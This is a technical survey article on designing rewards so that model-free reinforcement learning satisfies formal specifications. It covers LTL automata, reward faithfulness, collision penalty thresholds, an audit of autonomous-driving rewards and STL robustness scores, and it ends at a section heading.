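# Reward design and formal guarantees in model-free reinforcement learning

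## What a guarantee about a learned controller says

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A learning program tries actions in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers have trained walking robots and robot hands this way. In formal verification, a separate tradition, an engineer writes a specification, a statement in formal logic of which runs of a system are acceptable, and then proves that the system satisfies it. A typical specification is "Never collide, and keep returning to the charging station."

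Many researchers have tried to combine the two, so that a controller learned by trial and error also comes with a guarantee about a specification. The difficulty is choosing the reward. The learning algorithm maximises reward and never uses the formula, so somebody has to design a reward for which maximising it also makes the formula most likely to hold. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) credits Sadigh and colleagues with the first attempt, in 2014, to derive such a reward from an automaton. The choice of reward is still an open problem, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls it a "crucial obstacle".

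### A robot with one lane to avoid

*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces the subject with a warehouse robot. The basic ideas need only a small warehouse with four places, which are a station where the robot collects parcels, a hall, a corridor and a forklift lane. From the station, the robot can only go to the hall. The short way back to the station takes one step but runs beside the lane, and one time in a hundred the robot slides into the lane and has to return to the hall. The long way goes through the corridor, takes two steps and never touches the lane. The robot's task is never to enter the lane and to keep returning to the station forever.

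This warehouse is a Markov decision process (MDP), the field's standard model of an environment. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to the next. A policy is the rule the controller uses to pick its next action. The controller has a choice only in the hall, so two policies matter, "always short" and "always long". A run is the endless sequence of states and actions that a policy produces.

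The learner knows the places and the actions but not the one-in-a-hundred probability. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the learner's access to the environment as a simulator with two operations. A reset puts the robot back at the start, and a step takes an action and returns a randomly drawn next state. The simulator may be the real robot. A model-based learner counts the outcomes, estimates the probabilities and plans with the estimates. A model-free learner skips the estimates and improves its policy directly from the sampled steps and rewards, which saves memory. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) counts on the order of |S|²|A| entries for a model with |S| states and |A| actions, while a model-free table needs |S||A|.

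### Rewards and Q-learning

An endless run yields an endless stream of rewards, and the learner needs a single figure for it. The usual choice is discounted reward, which multiplies each later reward by a discount factor γ, usually below one, once per step:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The main alternative to discounting is average reward, the long-run reward per step, which weights early and late steps equally.

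Q-learning is the standard model-free algorithm. It keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, an estimate of the discounted reward that follows if the robot takes a in s and acts as well as possible from then on. After every step, which yields a reward r and a next state s′, the algorithm moves one entry towards what it has just observed:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr)$$

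The learning rate α sets how far each update moves an entry. Suppose that the table starts at zero, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and each arrival at the station earns 1. When the robot takes the short way to the station, the entry for "hall, short" rises to 0.5. When it drives out again, it earns nothing, but the hall now has an entry of 0.5, so "station, leave" rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. These updates spread the value of a reward back to the decisions that led to it, without using transition probabilities.

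Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the algorithm's table of values converges with probability one to the true optimal values under four conditions. Rewards must be bounded, the learner must store its values in a plain look-up table, and it must try every action in every state infinitely often. For each state-action pair, the learning rates must also sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, which a rate that shrinks like 1/n achieves and a constant rate of 0.5 does not. The main proof relies on discounting, because when γ is below one, an exact update of the whole table shrinks its largest error by at least that factor. At γ = 1, as Chang and Bansal point out, this shrinkage disappears. Watkins and Dayan also sketched an undiscounted version for environments in which the agent always ends up in an absorbing goal state.

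### From the sentence to an automaton

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual language for specifications of this sort. Its formulas speak about labels, the basic facts that hold in a state. A labelling function attaches "station" to the station, "lane" to the lane and nothing to the hall or the corridor. Four operators then place the labels in time:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p | p holds in the next state |
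| F p | p holds at least once, now or later |
| G p | p holds always |
| p U q | q eventually holds, and p holds until then |

The robot's task becomes G ¬lane ∧ G F station. The first half means that the robot is never in the lane. In the second half, F station means that the robot visits the station now or at some later point. The G in front means that this must hold at every moment, so the robot must visit the station infinitely often.

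A small automaton can monitor this formula while the robot drives. It has two states, "clear" and "failed", and starts in "clear". The label "lane" moves it to "failed", which has no exit. In "clear", the label "station" triggers an accepting transition. A run satisfies the specification exactly when accepting transitions occur infinitely often, a rule known as Büchi acceptance. These transitions stop if the robot ever enters the lane or no longer returns to the station. Requirements on infinite runs that a finite automaton can monitor are called omega-regular objectives, and they include everything that LTL can express. Some need a more complex automaton than this one. For example, a Büchi automaton for F G station ("from some point on, stay at the station") has to guess when that point has come.

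The product runs the environment and the automaton side by side. Each of its states pairs an environment state with an automaton state, so "hall, clear" and "hall, failed" are different states even though the robot is in the same spot. Policies and rewards defined on the product can therefore depend on what has already happened.

A policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that a run meets the specification. It is one for "always long" and zero for "always short". The second value is zero because the chance of n clean trips in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for ten trips and about four in 100,000 for a thousand, and approaches zero as n grows.

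A reward machine has a similar structure but a different purpose. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite automaton with a set of states U, an initial state, possibly some terminal states, and two functions. One function maps the current machine state and the current labels to the next machine state, and the other assigns each machine state the reward that applies in it. In the paper's example, a robot fetches coffee and brings it to an office without stepping on the decorations. Reaching the office earns 1 if the robot has the coffee and 0 if it does not, so the reward depends on position and machine state together. Ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning can then learn from pairs of position and machine state. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that also has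 an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for irreversible failure.

A reward machine specifies a reward. Hahn, Perez and colleagues observe in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* that a designer can attach any number to any event in the machine, whether or not those numbers agree with some formula. For the warehouse, an obvious machine has the states "clear" and "failed", gives 1 for each arrival at the station while in "clear", and gives 0 otherwise.

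### Four conditions

Whoever asserts that a learned controller satisfies its specification asserts four things at once:

1. The formula and the labels express what the designer meant.
2. The reward is faithful: every policy that maximises it also maximises the satisfaction probability.
3. The algorithm, with the settings of the actual training run, reaches the reward's maximum.
4. The controller operates in the environment for which it learned.

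People get formulas wrong more often than one might expect. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students of an applied logic course and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. The researchers made errors similar to the students', and the most common source of errors was translating an English sentence into a formula, which a designer also has to do. The project began at a talk on robot planning, where the speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake that nobody in the room caught. In the warehouse, swapping two letters is enough to get the formula wrong. If the designer writes F G station instead of G F station, the formula requires the robot to stop at the station for good, which is impossible there. Every policy then satisfies the formula with probability zero and is trivially optimal, so a learner could meet a guarantee of optimality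 without learning anything.

Wrong labels cause a different kind of failure. If the robot's sensor misses brief excursions into the lane, the automaton stays in "clear" and the short way looks perfect. Most methods for learning reward machines assume flawless labels, according to Parac and colleagues, who build a method for noisy ones. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) describes a car that must decide from camera and LiDAR data whether a pedestrian is crossing. Labeling errors can also accumulate, since one wrong label can put the automaton in the wrong state for the rest of the run. In an example from *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), a mining robot mistakes a cheaper mineral for gold, heads for the depot and fails its task.

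Faithfulness has an exact definition. Alur and colleagues consider a translation that takes the states, the actions, the initial state, the labels and the specification φ, and returns a new objective φ′, such as a reward with a discount factor. The translation preserves optimality if, for every possible choice of transition probabilities,

$$\Pi_{\text{opt}}(\mathcal{M}, \varphi') \subseteq \Pi_{\text{opt}}(\mathcal{M}, \varphi)$$

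where Π_opt is the set of optimal policies in the environment 𝓜. The demanding part is "for every possible choice". The designer fixes the reward before anyone knows the probabilities, so a reward that happens to work in one building is not enough.

The obvious reward machine for the warehouse fails this test. Let p be the chance that a trip by the short way stays clear of the lane. Counting from the hall, the discounted reward of "always short" is p/(1 − pγ²) and that of "always long" is γ/(1 − γ³). With p = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, these are 5.0 and 3.3, so the short way maximizes the reward even though its satisfaction probability is zero. The long way earns more only when γ is larger than p, so in this building any discount factor above 0.99 makes the reward faithful. If the short way entered the lane once in a thousand trips, the designer would need a discount factor above 0.999, but the learner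 is not given p. Average reward ranks the two routes correctly in this example, with one third per step for the long way and zero for the short. Chang and Bansal describe the same kind of dependence in published model-free translations for omega-regular objectives, which become faithful only past a threshold that depends on the unknown probabilities.

The arithmetic reflects a difference in what the two measures count. Whether a policy meets a specification of this kind does not depend on how frequently accepting transitions occur. Hahn and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a policy certain to produce an accepting transition every ten steps is better than one that offers an accepting transition at each step but half the time does not accept at all. Discounted reward can easily be higher for the second policy.

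Whether the learner reaches the maximum depends on the algorithm, and practice departs from the theorem in several ways. Training stops after finitely many steps, often with a constant learning rate. Large problems need a neural network in place of the table, and Toro Icarte and colleagues note that DQN, the deep version of Q-learning, no longer has the guarantee of convergence. A policy that earns nearly the best reward can also be the wrong one. In the warehouse with γ at 0.991, just above the threshold, the reward is faithful, with 37.0 for the long way and 35.7 for the short. But a learner that ends up within 4% of the best possible reward may still have settled on the short way, which is certain to enter the lane.

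The last condition concerns the environment where the controller runs. Suppose the robot trained in a simulator in which the short way never fails. In the simulator, the short way is the best policy by any measure, with a satisfaction probability of one and a discounted reward of 5.3 at γ = 0.9. In the real building, its discounted reward is 5.0 and its satisfaction probability is zero. Jothimurugan and colleagues state that, in general, a small change in the transition probabilities changes a policy's discounted reward only slightly but can sharply reduce its probability of satisfying an infinite-horizon specification.

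### Why an unfaithful reward leaves no trace in training

A convergence proof such as that of Watkins and Dayan bears on the third condition only. Its hypotheses mention rewards, learning rates and how often the learner tries each action. They do not mention a specification, and the optimum to which the table converges is, by definition, the policy with the highest discounted reward. The theorem holds for any bounded reward whatever. Multiply every reward in the warehouse by −1 and it holds just as well. (At γ = 0.9 the learner would then converge to the long way, and satisfy the specification by accident.)

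Suppose an engineer trains the robot with the unfaithful reward, in episodes that start at the station and last 20 steps. A robot on the long way collects 6 arrivals per episode. As the learner discovers the short way, the average rises to about 9.5 and levels off, and the values in the table settle. In nine episodes out of ten, the robot never enters the lane. These are signs of successful training, and they are accurate, because the learner has found the maximum of the reward it received. A separate count of lane entries would reveal the problem here, but would probably miss it if the slide happened only once in 10,000 trips. Even then, the satisfaction probability of the short way would be zero.

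More training does not correct an unfaithful reward either. More time or a better learning rate may help an algorithm that has not yet converged, but if the reward is unfaithful, a better optimiser reaches the wrong policy sooner.

Experiments by Hahn and colleagues illustrate how little one can tell about satisfaction from the learner's own figures. They ran Q-learning with four reward schemes on eleven small problems and selected good settings in two ways. First they kept the settings whose estimated reward in the Q-table was within 5% of the best. Then they froze the resulting policies and used a model checker, a program that computes probabilities exactly from a known model, to find the satisfaction probability. On ten of the eleven problems, for at least one reward scheme, the fastest setting that had passed on reward failed on satisfaction. These settings could not be distinguished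 from the good ones using the Q-table alone. The model checker could distinguish them only by using transition probabilities that a model-free learner does not have.

### Four kinds of guarantee

The word "guarantee" covers several different statements in this literature.

A learner is optimal in the limit if the values of the policies π₁, π₂, … that it outputs approach the best achievable value with probability one. For a specification, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, write this as J(πₙ) → J*, where J is the probability of satisfying the specification and J* is its highest possible value. Watkins and Dayan prove the corresponding result for discounted reward, which applies to the specification only if the reward is faithful. A learner that converges in the limit can still have a bad policy after a million steps, and the definition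 includes no rule for when to stop.

A stronger guarantee is that the policy will be nearly optimal after a stated number of samples. The standard form is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the theorem gives a number of samples after which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy is within ε of the optimum. This number may depend on ε, δ and the size of the environment, but not on the transition probabilities. Jothimurugan and colleagues explain that the learner must be able to tell that it has sampled enough without knowing those probabilities. Alur and colleagues use a variant that limits how many times the learner outputs a policy more than ε below the optimum. In both versions, it matters whether the optimum is defined by the reward or by the specification.

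A policy satisfies a specification with probability one if the runs that violate the specification have total probability zero, as with "always long". Theorems about this property often assume that such a policy exists. A theorem with that assumption does not apply if an unavoidable hazard limits the best achievable satisfaction probability to 0.8. Satisfaction with probability one is also easily confused with convergence with probability one, which concerns randomness in training. For example, in the warehouse at γ = 0.9, Q-learning converges with probability one to a policy that violates its specification with probability one.

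Finally, an engineer can check the finished controller on a model. With the policy fixed, a model checker uses the model's transition probabilities to compute the probability that the policy satisfies the formula. The result does not depend on the reward or on whether learning converged, so the check would reveal the short way. It does depend on the formula, the labels and how well the model matches the building. The check also requires a model, which model-free learning was meant to make unnecessary.

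## Penalising failure: collision costs and how large they must be

The most common way to make a learned controller avoid accidents is to keep the task reward and subtract a penalty when the system fails. If the task reward is r per step, the learner receives r − p in a step where the system fails. The penalty represents the safety half of a specification ("never enter the lane"), and the task reward represents the other half ("keep returning to the station"). This method needs no automaton and works with any learning algorithm, so the designer only has to choose the size of p.

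Most designers choose the size of a failure penalty by judgement. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) asked when a penalty guarantees that every policy optimal for the penalised reward avoids failure and earns as much as any failure-free policy can.

### The point of no return

Failure can become unavoidable some time before it happens. In one example, a robot drives along a shelf and breaks if it hits the floor. Once it has rolled over the edge, no action can prevent failure, though it has not failed yet. The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one policy avoids failure forever. In this example, it includes positions on the shelf but not those in mid-air.

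The theorem assumes a deterministic system, bounded rewards, and a maximum time T_f that the system can last outside the kernel. Under these assumptions, a finite threshold p* exists. With any penalty above p*, every optimal controller that starts inside the kernel stays there and achieves the highest return a safe controller can.

The proof compares two kinds of run. A safe run never incurs the penalty, so its return does not depend on p. A run that leaves the kernel incurs the penalty within T_f steps, and its return falls without limit as p grows. Above some finite threshold for p, leaving the kernel is therefore worse than staying in it, from every state where the controller has the choice. A penalty far above the threshold does no harm in theory, because the optimal controller never incurs it.

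In discrete time the paper gives this value for the threshold:

$$p^\star=\Bigl[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{R_{\text{out}}-R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma}-V_{\min}\Bigr]\cdot\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}$$

R_U is the highest reward available outside the kernel. R_out is the highest reward for an action that does not lead into the kernel, and R_in is the lowest reward for one that does. V_min is the return of the best safe controller from the least favourable state in the kernel. The formula is an upper bound, and a smaller penalty is sometimes enough. The last factor matters most, because it makes the threshold grow exponentially with the time to failure.

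### How fast the threshold grows

Suppose that a safe policy earns 0 forever, while a reckless one earns 1 per step for 50 steps and then fails. The reckless policy's discounted return is

$$\frac{1-\gamma^{50}}{1-\gamma}-\gamma^{50}p$$

and it drops below zero only if p exceeds (γ⁻⁵⁰ − 1)/(1 − γ). The table gives this minimum for three discount factors, and for a reckless policy that lasts twice as long.

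| Discount factor | Failure after 50 steps | Failure after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 65 | 173 |
| 0.95 | 240 | 3,360 |
| 0.9 | 1,930 | 376,000 |

At a discount factor of 0.95, the general formula gives 241 for 50 steps, because it includes one more reward, in the step where the failure occurs. Without discounting, any penalty above 50 would be enough. At a discount factor of 0.9, a loss 50 steps away is weighted at about half a percent of its size, so the designer has to make the penalty almost 200 times larger to offset the discount.

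*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses the same comparison in a slightly different set-up, where a failed system stays failed and receives a penalty C at every later step. If failure follows an unsafe action within H steps, and task rewards lie between r_min and r_max, C must exceed (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max. For the reckless policy with a discount factor of 0.95, this threshold is 12 per step, or a discounted total of 240 if the penalty continues forever.

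The penalty needed also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues computed thresholds for a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. When the reward was 1 at the desired orbit and 0 elsewhere, any penalty above zero was enough. When they instead rewarded the satellite for being near the right altitude regardless of its speed, it could earn rewards even after failure had become inevitable, and the threshold rose to 111. A reward that penalised high speed and thruster use had a threshold of 136, because staying safe now lowered the task reward. Engineers add rewards of both kinds to speed up learning. A designer can keep the threshold low by placing positive rewards only where failure is still avoidable, and by penalising the earliest sign of an inevitable failure rather than the failure itself.

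These are guidelines, because an engineer can seldom compute the threshold. The formula requires the kernel, the longest time to failure and the value of the best safe controller, which all depend on dynamics that a model-free learner does not know. Choosing an enormous penalty to be safe causes other problems in practice, such as poor exploration and numerical instability. The proof also assumes exact values. When a neural network replaces the table, changing values outside the kernel can disturb those inside it, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty still suffices.

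### When actions have uncertain results

The theorem does not cover the warehouse robot, since its short way back to the station sometimes ends in the forklift lane. A penalty can still work there, because the long way carries no risk. We add a penalty for first entering the lane to the reward machine that gives 1 per arrival until then. At a discount factor of 0.9 and one slide in 100 trips, the long way becomes optimal once the penalty exceeds 33. This threshold rises to 365 with one slide in 1,000 trips and to about 3,690 with one in 10,000. Rarer accidents require larger penalties, so no single penalty works for every building. Alur and colleagues proved more generally that no discounted reward fixed in advance captures safety in every environment.

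On a public road, even a longer route carries some risk of a crash. Suppose that a car can take a fast route, which earns an average of 10 per trip before any crash penalty and ends in a crash once in 100 trips, or a slow route, which earns 8 and ends in a crash once in 1,000. It can also stay parked and earn 0. The fast route is best if the crash penalty is below about 222, the slow route is best between 222 and 8,000, and staying parked is best above 8,000. The penalty is therefore an exchange rate between progress and accidents. It does not limit the accident rate, because with a penalty of 1,000, a trip worth 8 is worth taking at a crash risk of up to 0.8%, and a trip worth 50 at a risk of up to 5%. It does not guarantee progress either, because a large enough penalty keeps the car parked.

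A designer cannot always set the crash risk to a permitted level by tuning the penalty, as a small counterexample from Massiani and colleagues shows. A controller can either stay where it is or take a reward and fail, and the designer permits a small discounted risk of failure. The best controller within that limit takes the risky action with probability 0.1. But the optimal policy for the penalised reward always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10, and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions has the same expected return, so the reward does not single out the best permitted one. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to make controllers worse at their task where no controller can rule out failure, and they recommend explicit limits on risk for such systems.

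What a sufficiently large penalty can do is push the risk down to the lowest achievable level. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, proved this for undiscounted tasks that always end, either at a goal or in an unsafe state. If ordinary rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the reward for entering an unsafe state must lie below R_min and also below

$$(R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

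where D, the diameter, is the longest expected time to the end of the task under any policy. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is 1 when actions fully decide the outcome and approaches 0 as chance takes over. With rewards between −1 and 0, a diameter of 20 and a controllability of 0.1, the penalty must exceed 200. (The paper also states that any milder penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, which is too strong. If one action leads to the goal for a reward of 1 and the other to an unsafe state, the formula gives a penalty of 1, but the goal is the better choice with no penalty at all.) The assumption that every task ends is important, because it excludes the parked car.

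A learner knows neither D nor C, so the algorithm in *ROSARL* replaces them with the gap between the highest and lowest values the learner has estimated so far, which amounts to setting C to 1. This is correct for a deterministic environment with a reachable goal. The proof does not cover this estimate in a noisy environment, although the penalty still grows as accidents lower the estimated values. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared fixed penalties from 0 to 5 in a grid world with a lava pit, where a random action replaced the learner's choice a quarter of the time. Small penalties produced policies that ended in the lava, and large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed reasonably well. On a harder simulated navigation task, it also led to far fewer failures than three standard methods, but with a lower return.

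### Learners that keep some randomness

Even in a deterministic system, the threshold theorem fails for entropy-regularised learning, a popular family of algorithms of which soft actor-critic (SAC) is the best known. These algorithms add a bonus for randomness to the reward. The bonus is the entropy of the policy's choice of action, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, multiplied by a constant α called the temperature. It encourages exploration, but it also changes which policy is optimal, so it still affects behaviour after learning has finished.

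Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, analysed how this affects penalties. The optimal policy now chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(q/α), where q is the action's value including future entropy. Because an exponential is never zero, every action keeps some probability, including the one that drives the robot off the shelf, so no finite penalty makes the policy strictly safe.

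A weaker guarantee still holds. For any tolerance δ above zero, there is a finite penalty above which every action that leaves the viability kernel has a probability of at most δ. A large enough penalty also brings the policy arbitrarily close to the best entropy-regularised policy that never leaves the kernel. Because action probabilities depend exponentially on action values, the penalty must create a gap of about 6.9α between the values of a safe action and a fatal one to make the fatal action a thousand times less likely. Doubling the temperature α doubles the required gap. In the paper's experiments on a grid with a cliff, a high enough temperature outweighed any fixed penalty.

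The tolerance applies to each decision, not to the whole run. A controller that takes a fatal action with probability 0.001 at every step has a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 steps, and over an endless run its satisfaction probability is zero, like that of the short way in the warehouse. Massiani and colleagues propose deploying the policy's mode instead, the controller that always takes the most probable action. Once the penalty exceeds some finite threshold, the mode is safe in the strict sense. Many engineers already deploy the mode, but the guarantee then covers a different policy from the one that collected the rewards in training.

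The randomness also has a benefit. Policies trained at higher temperatures kept further from the cliff, and in simulations of a pendulum and a hopping robot, their modes withstood more disturbance. At high temperatures, some hopping robots learned to stand still, which was safe and earned the reward for staying upright.

### An audit of driving rewards

Autonomous driving shows how designers choose penalties without a theorem to guide them. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the reward functions in 19 papers, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They reconstructed the full reward for ten of the papers, mostly by writing to the researchers. They applied eight sanity checks. A reward that fails any of the first four is flawed, and failing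 any of the others is a warning.

| Check | Problem it looks for | Papers with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of for outcomes, without a proof that they are harmless | 13 of 19, and arguably 2 more |
| 2. Preference order | A higher return for a drive that people consider worse | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Risk tolerance | A tolerance for crashes beyond what people accept | 9 of 9 |
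| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns extra reward | No blatant case, one subtle one |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that do not affect the reward | No count |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Outcomes that enter the reward twice | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Adjusting the reward until the trained agent drives well | 8 of 8 that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | No full account of the reward, discount factor, time step or end of an episode | 9 of 10 |

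The second check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with one that stays parked. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation give the crash a higher return. A clear example is the reward in the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It adds 1 per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for a collision with total damage and up to 2 for leaving the lane. On a one-kilometre route, the return is 501 for the crash, 0 for the parked car and 1,003 for a successful trip. The collision penalty would have to be about 500 before parking had a higher return than crashing.

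For the two rewards that pass, the third check is to calculate how often a car can crash before driving becomes worse than staying parked. One of them, for crossing intersections, gives −10 for a collision, −0.01 per time step and +1 for arriving. The total is 0.8 for a successful trip, −10.1 for a crash halfway and −1 for waiting until time runs out. Driving and waiting therefore have the same expected return when 83.5% of trips succeed, so driving is still optimal when almost one trip in six ends in a crash. Because the trips are only about 20 metres long, this break-even rate is equivalent to one collision per 0.11 km.

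The other reward has the strictest standard of the nine, with a break-even rate of one collision per 1.02 km. The penalty for a crash at the car's average speed is more than 2,300, but the break-even rate is still high because waiting until time runs out incurs a penalty of 120, a successful trip incurs only 31, and each trip covers just 40 metres. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than the break-even rate.

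The calculations rest on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine papers concerns a racing game, where safety standards for real roads do not apply. Knox and colleagues expect the overall findings to hold under other assumptions, which is plausible given how large the gaps are. The audit measures only the reward, and a car trained on it may crash more or less often than the break-even rate.

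Trial and error can hide the difference between the two. Designers who adjust a reward until the agent drives acceptably are testing it with only one algorithm and one length of training. The agent may drive well only because it has not yet found the behaviour that the reward favours. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final agent for longer than the ones they used for tuning, which gives it more time to find that behaviour. They also point out that shaping rewards, such as those for keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, can speed up learning while lowering the quality of the best policy. None of the eight shaped rewards they studied in detail came with an argument that it avoids this problem, although a form of shaping that provably keeps the best policy has existed since 1999.

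One argument for small collision penalties is that large ones teach an unskilled agent not to move. It crashes so often that staying parked is its best option, and it learns nothing about driving while parked. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens, but instead of a lenient reward they suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or raising the penalty to its true value as the agent improves. *DriveMind* (2025) reports baselines that ended up almost stationary after training on a reward that penalised collisions but gave nothing for progress. Standing still is optimal under such a reward however well the car can drive, so more skill would not have helped.

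### Driving rewards since the audit

Later reviews found similar practice. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, report that the simplest safety term is still a hand-picked number for any collision, and that most papers add it to the other terms without giving safety priority. They found no automatic method for validating a reward. The only procedure they identified was Knox and colleagues' set of checks, which they consider hard to carry out by hand in a domain as complex as driving. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes weighted sums as typical, and warns that extra terms make tuning harder and can give the learner conflicting signals.

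Recent reward functions have the same form. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines rewards for progress and speed with a fixed crash penalty. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a reward of 25 for completing a trip and penalises hitting a vehicle by 10 and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist by 15. Without a separate limit on risk, these values make driving better than earning nothing until five trips in eight end with an injured pedestrian or cyclist. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a large collision penalty so that avoiding collisions "dominates all other driving objectives". Whether a penalty achieves this depends on the discount factor, how long before the crash the car made the decision that led to it,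 and how much reward the car earned in between. In traffic, it also depends on probabilities that nobody knows beforehand.

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, tried a different fix. They used a crash penalty that rises with the car's speed at impact, and added a continuous risk penalty that grows as the car gets too close to another vehicle for the speeds involved. The risk penalty applies at the decision that leads to an accident, which is where it should apply according to the theory of safe value functions. They also removed the penalty for running out of time, so that waiting at an intersection is penalised less. They trained cars in CARLA with three versions of the reward and tested them at unfamiliar intersections without traffic lights. In light traffic, 42.5% of trips ended in a collision when the reward covered only progress and traffic rules,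 and 35.5% when it also covered driving style and comfort. With the risk penalty, 19.6% ended in a collision, but the car left the road in 7.3% of trips, up from 0.2% with the second version. In the densest traffic, the risk penalty lowered the collision rate from 62.7% to 38.8%.

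## Using a formula's robustness score as the reward

A designer who penalizes failures has to choose the size of the penalty by hand. Another line of work computes the reward from the specification. When a requirement concerns measured quantities such as distance or speed, a program can use the formula to compute the margin by which a run met it, and the learner can receive this score as its reward.

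### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) differs from LTL in that its basic statements are inequalities about signals, such as "the nearest obstacle is more than 1 metre away", and its operators have time bounds. G with the subscript [0,10] means "at every moment of the next 10 seconds", and F with the same subscript means "at some moment in the next 10 seconds".

The robustness score ρ of a run is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. For a single inequality, the score is the margin by which it holds. "And" and "always" take the minimum of the scores they cover, "or" and "eventually" take the maximum, and negation reverses the sign. Let d be a robot's distance to the nearest obstacle and g its distance to the centre of a goal with a radius of half a metre. Then "always keep 1 metre away" and "reach the goal within 10 seconds" have the scores

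$$\rho(G_{[0,10]}\,d>1)=\min_{0\le t\le 10}(d_t-1),\qquad \rho(F_{[0,10]}\,g<0.5)=\max_{0\le t\le 10}(0.5-g_t)$$

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to obstacle, d | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| d − 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | **0.3** | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Distance to goal, g | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 − g | −5.5 | −4.0 | −2.5 | −1.1 | −0.1 | **0.4** |

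In this run, the obstacle requirement scores 0.3, the goal requirement scores 0.4, and the two together score 0.3. The run would still satisfy both if every distance were wrong by up to 0.2 metres. Each score depends on a single moment, so if the robot had passed the obstacle at a distance of 0.8 metres, the run would have scored −0.2, however well it went otherwise.

### From a score to a reward

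Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, adapted the score to Q-learning. They had to overcome two obstacles. The right action can depend on the past, for instance on whether the robot has already visited region A. The score also exists only once the run is over, whereas Q-learning adds up rewards from single steps. To supply the past, they replaced the current state with a short history, which turned a world of 16 cells into 676 three-step histories. To get rewards for single steps, they started from a smooth approximation of the maximum:

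$$\max(x_1,\dots,x_n)\approx\frac1\beta\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\beta x_i}$$

The approximation is too high by at most log(n)/β, so a large β makes it accurate. The method then drops the logarithm and uses each term of the sum as the reward for one step. A step with score ρ receives a reward of exp(βρ) for "eventually" and −exp(−βρ) for "always".

In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) gave the exact score as a reward once, at the end of the run, and used a learning algorithm that compares whole runs. Their logic resembles STL but makes time bounds optional. A Baxter robot learned to put bread in a toaster from a formula that required it to avoid the table and the toaster's body, reach the slot, keep the gripper closed until then and open it afterwards. It succeeded in all ten test trials. With a hand-tuned reward, it never learned when to open the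 gripper. In simulation, the learner trained on the score also outperformed learners trained on two conventional rewards in a task with three goals in a fixed order. However, the comparison used average robustness, which only the first learner had been trained to maximise.

They also had to rescale the gripper's readings to match the other signals, because otherwise the learner might improve on one subtask but not the others. Rescaling an inequality never changes which runs satisfy the formula, but it does change the average score and can therefore change which policy is best.

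### What smoothing changes

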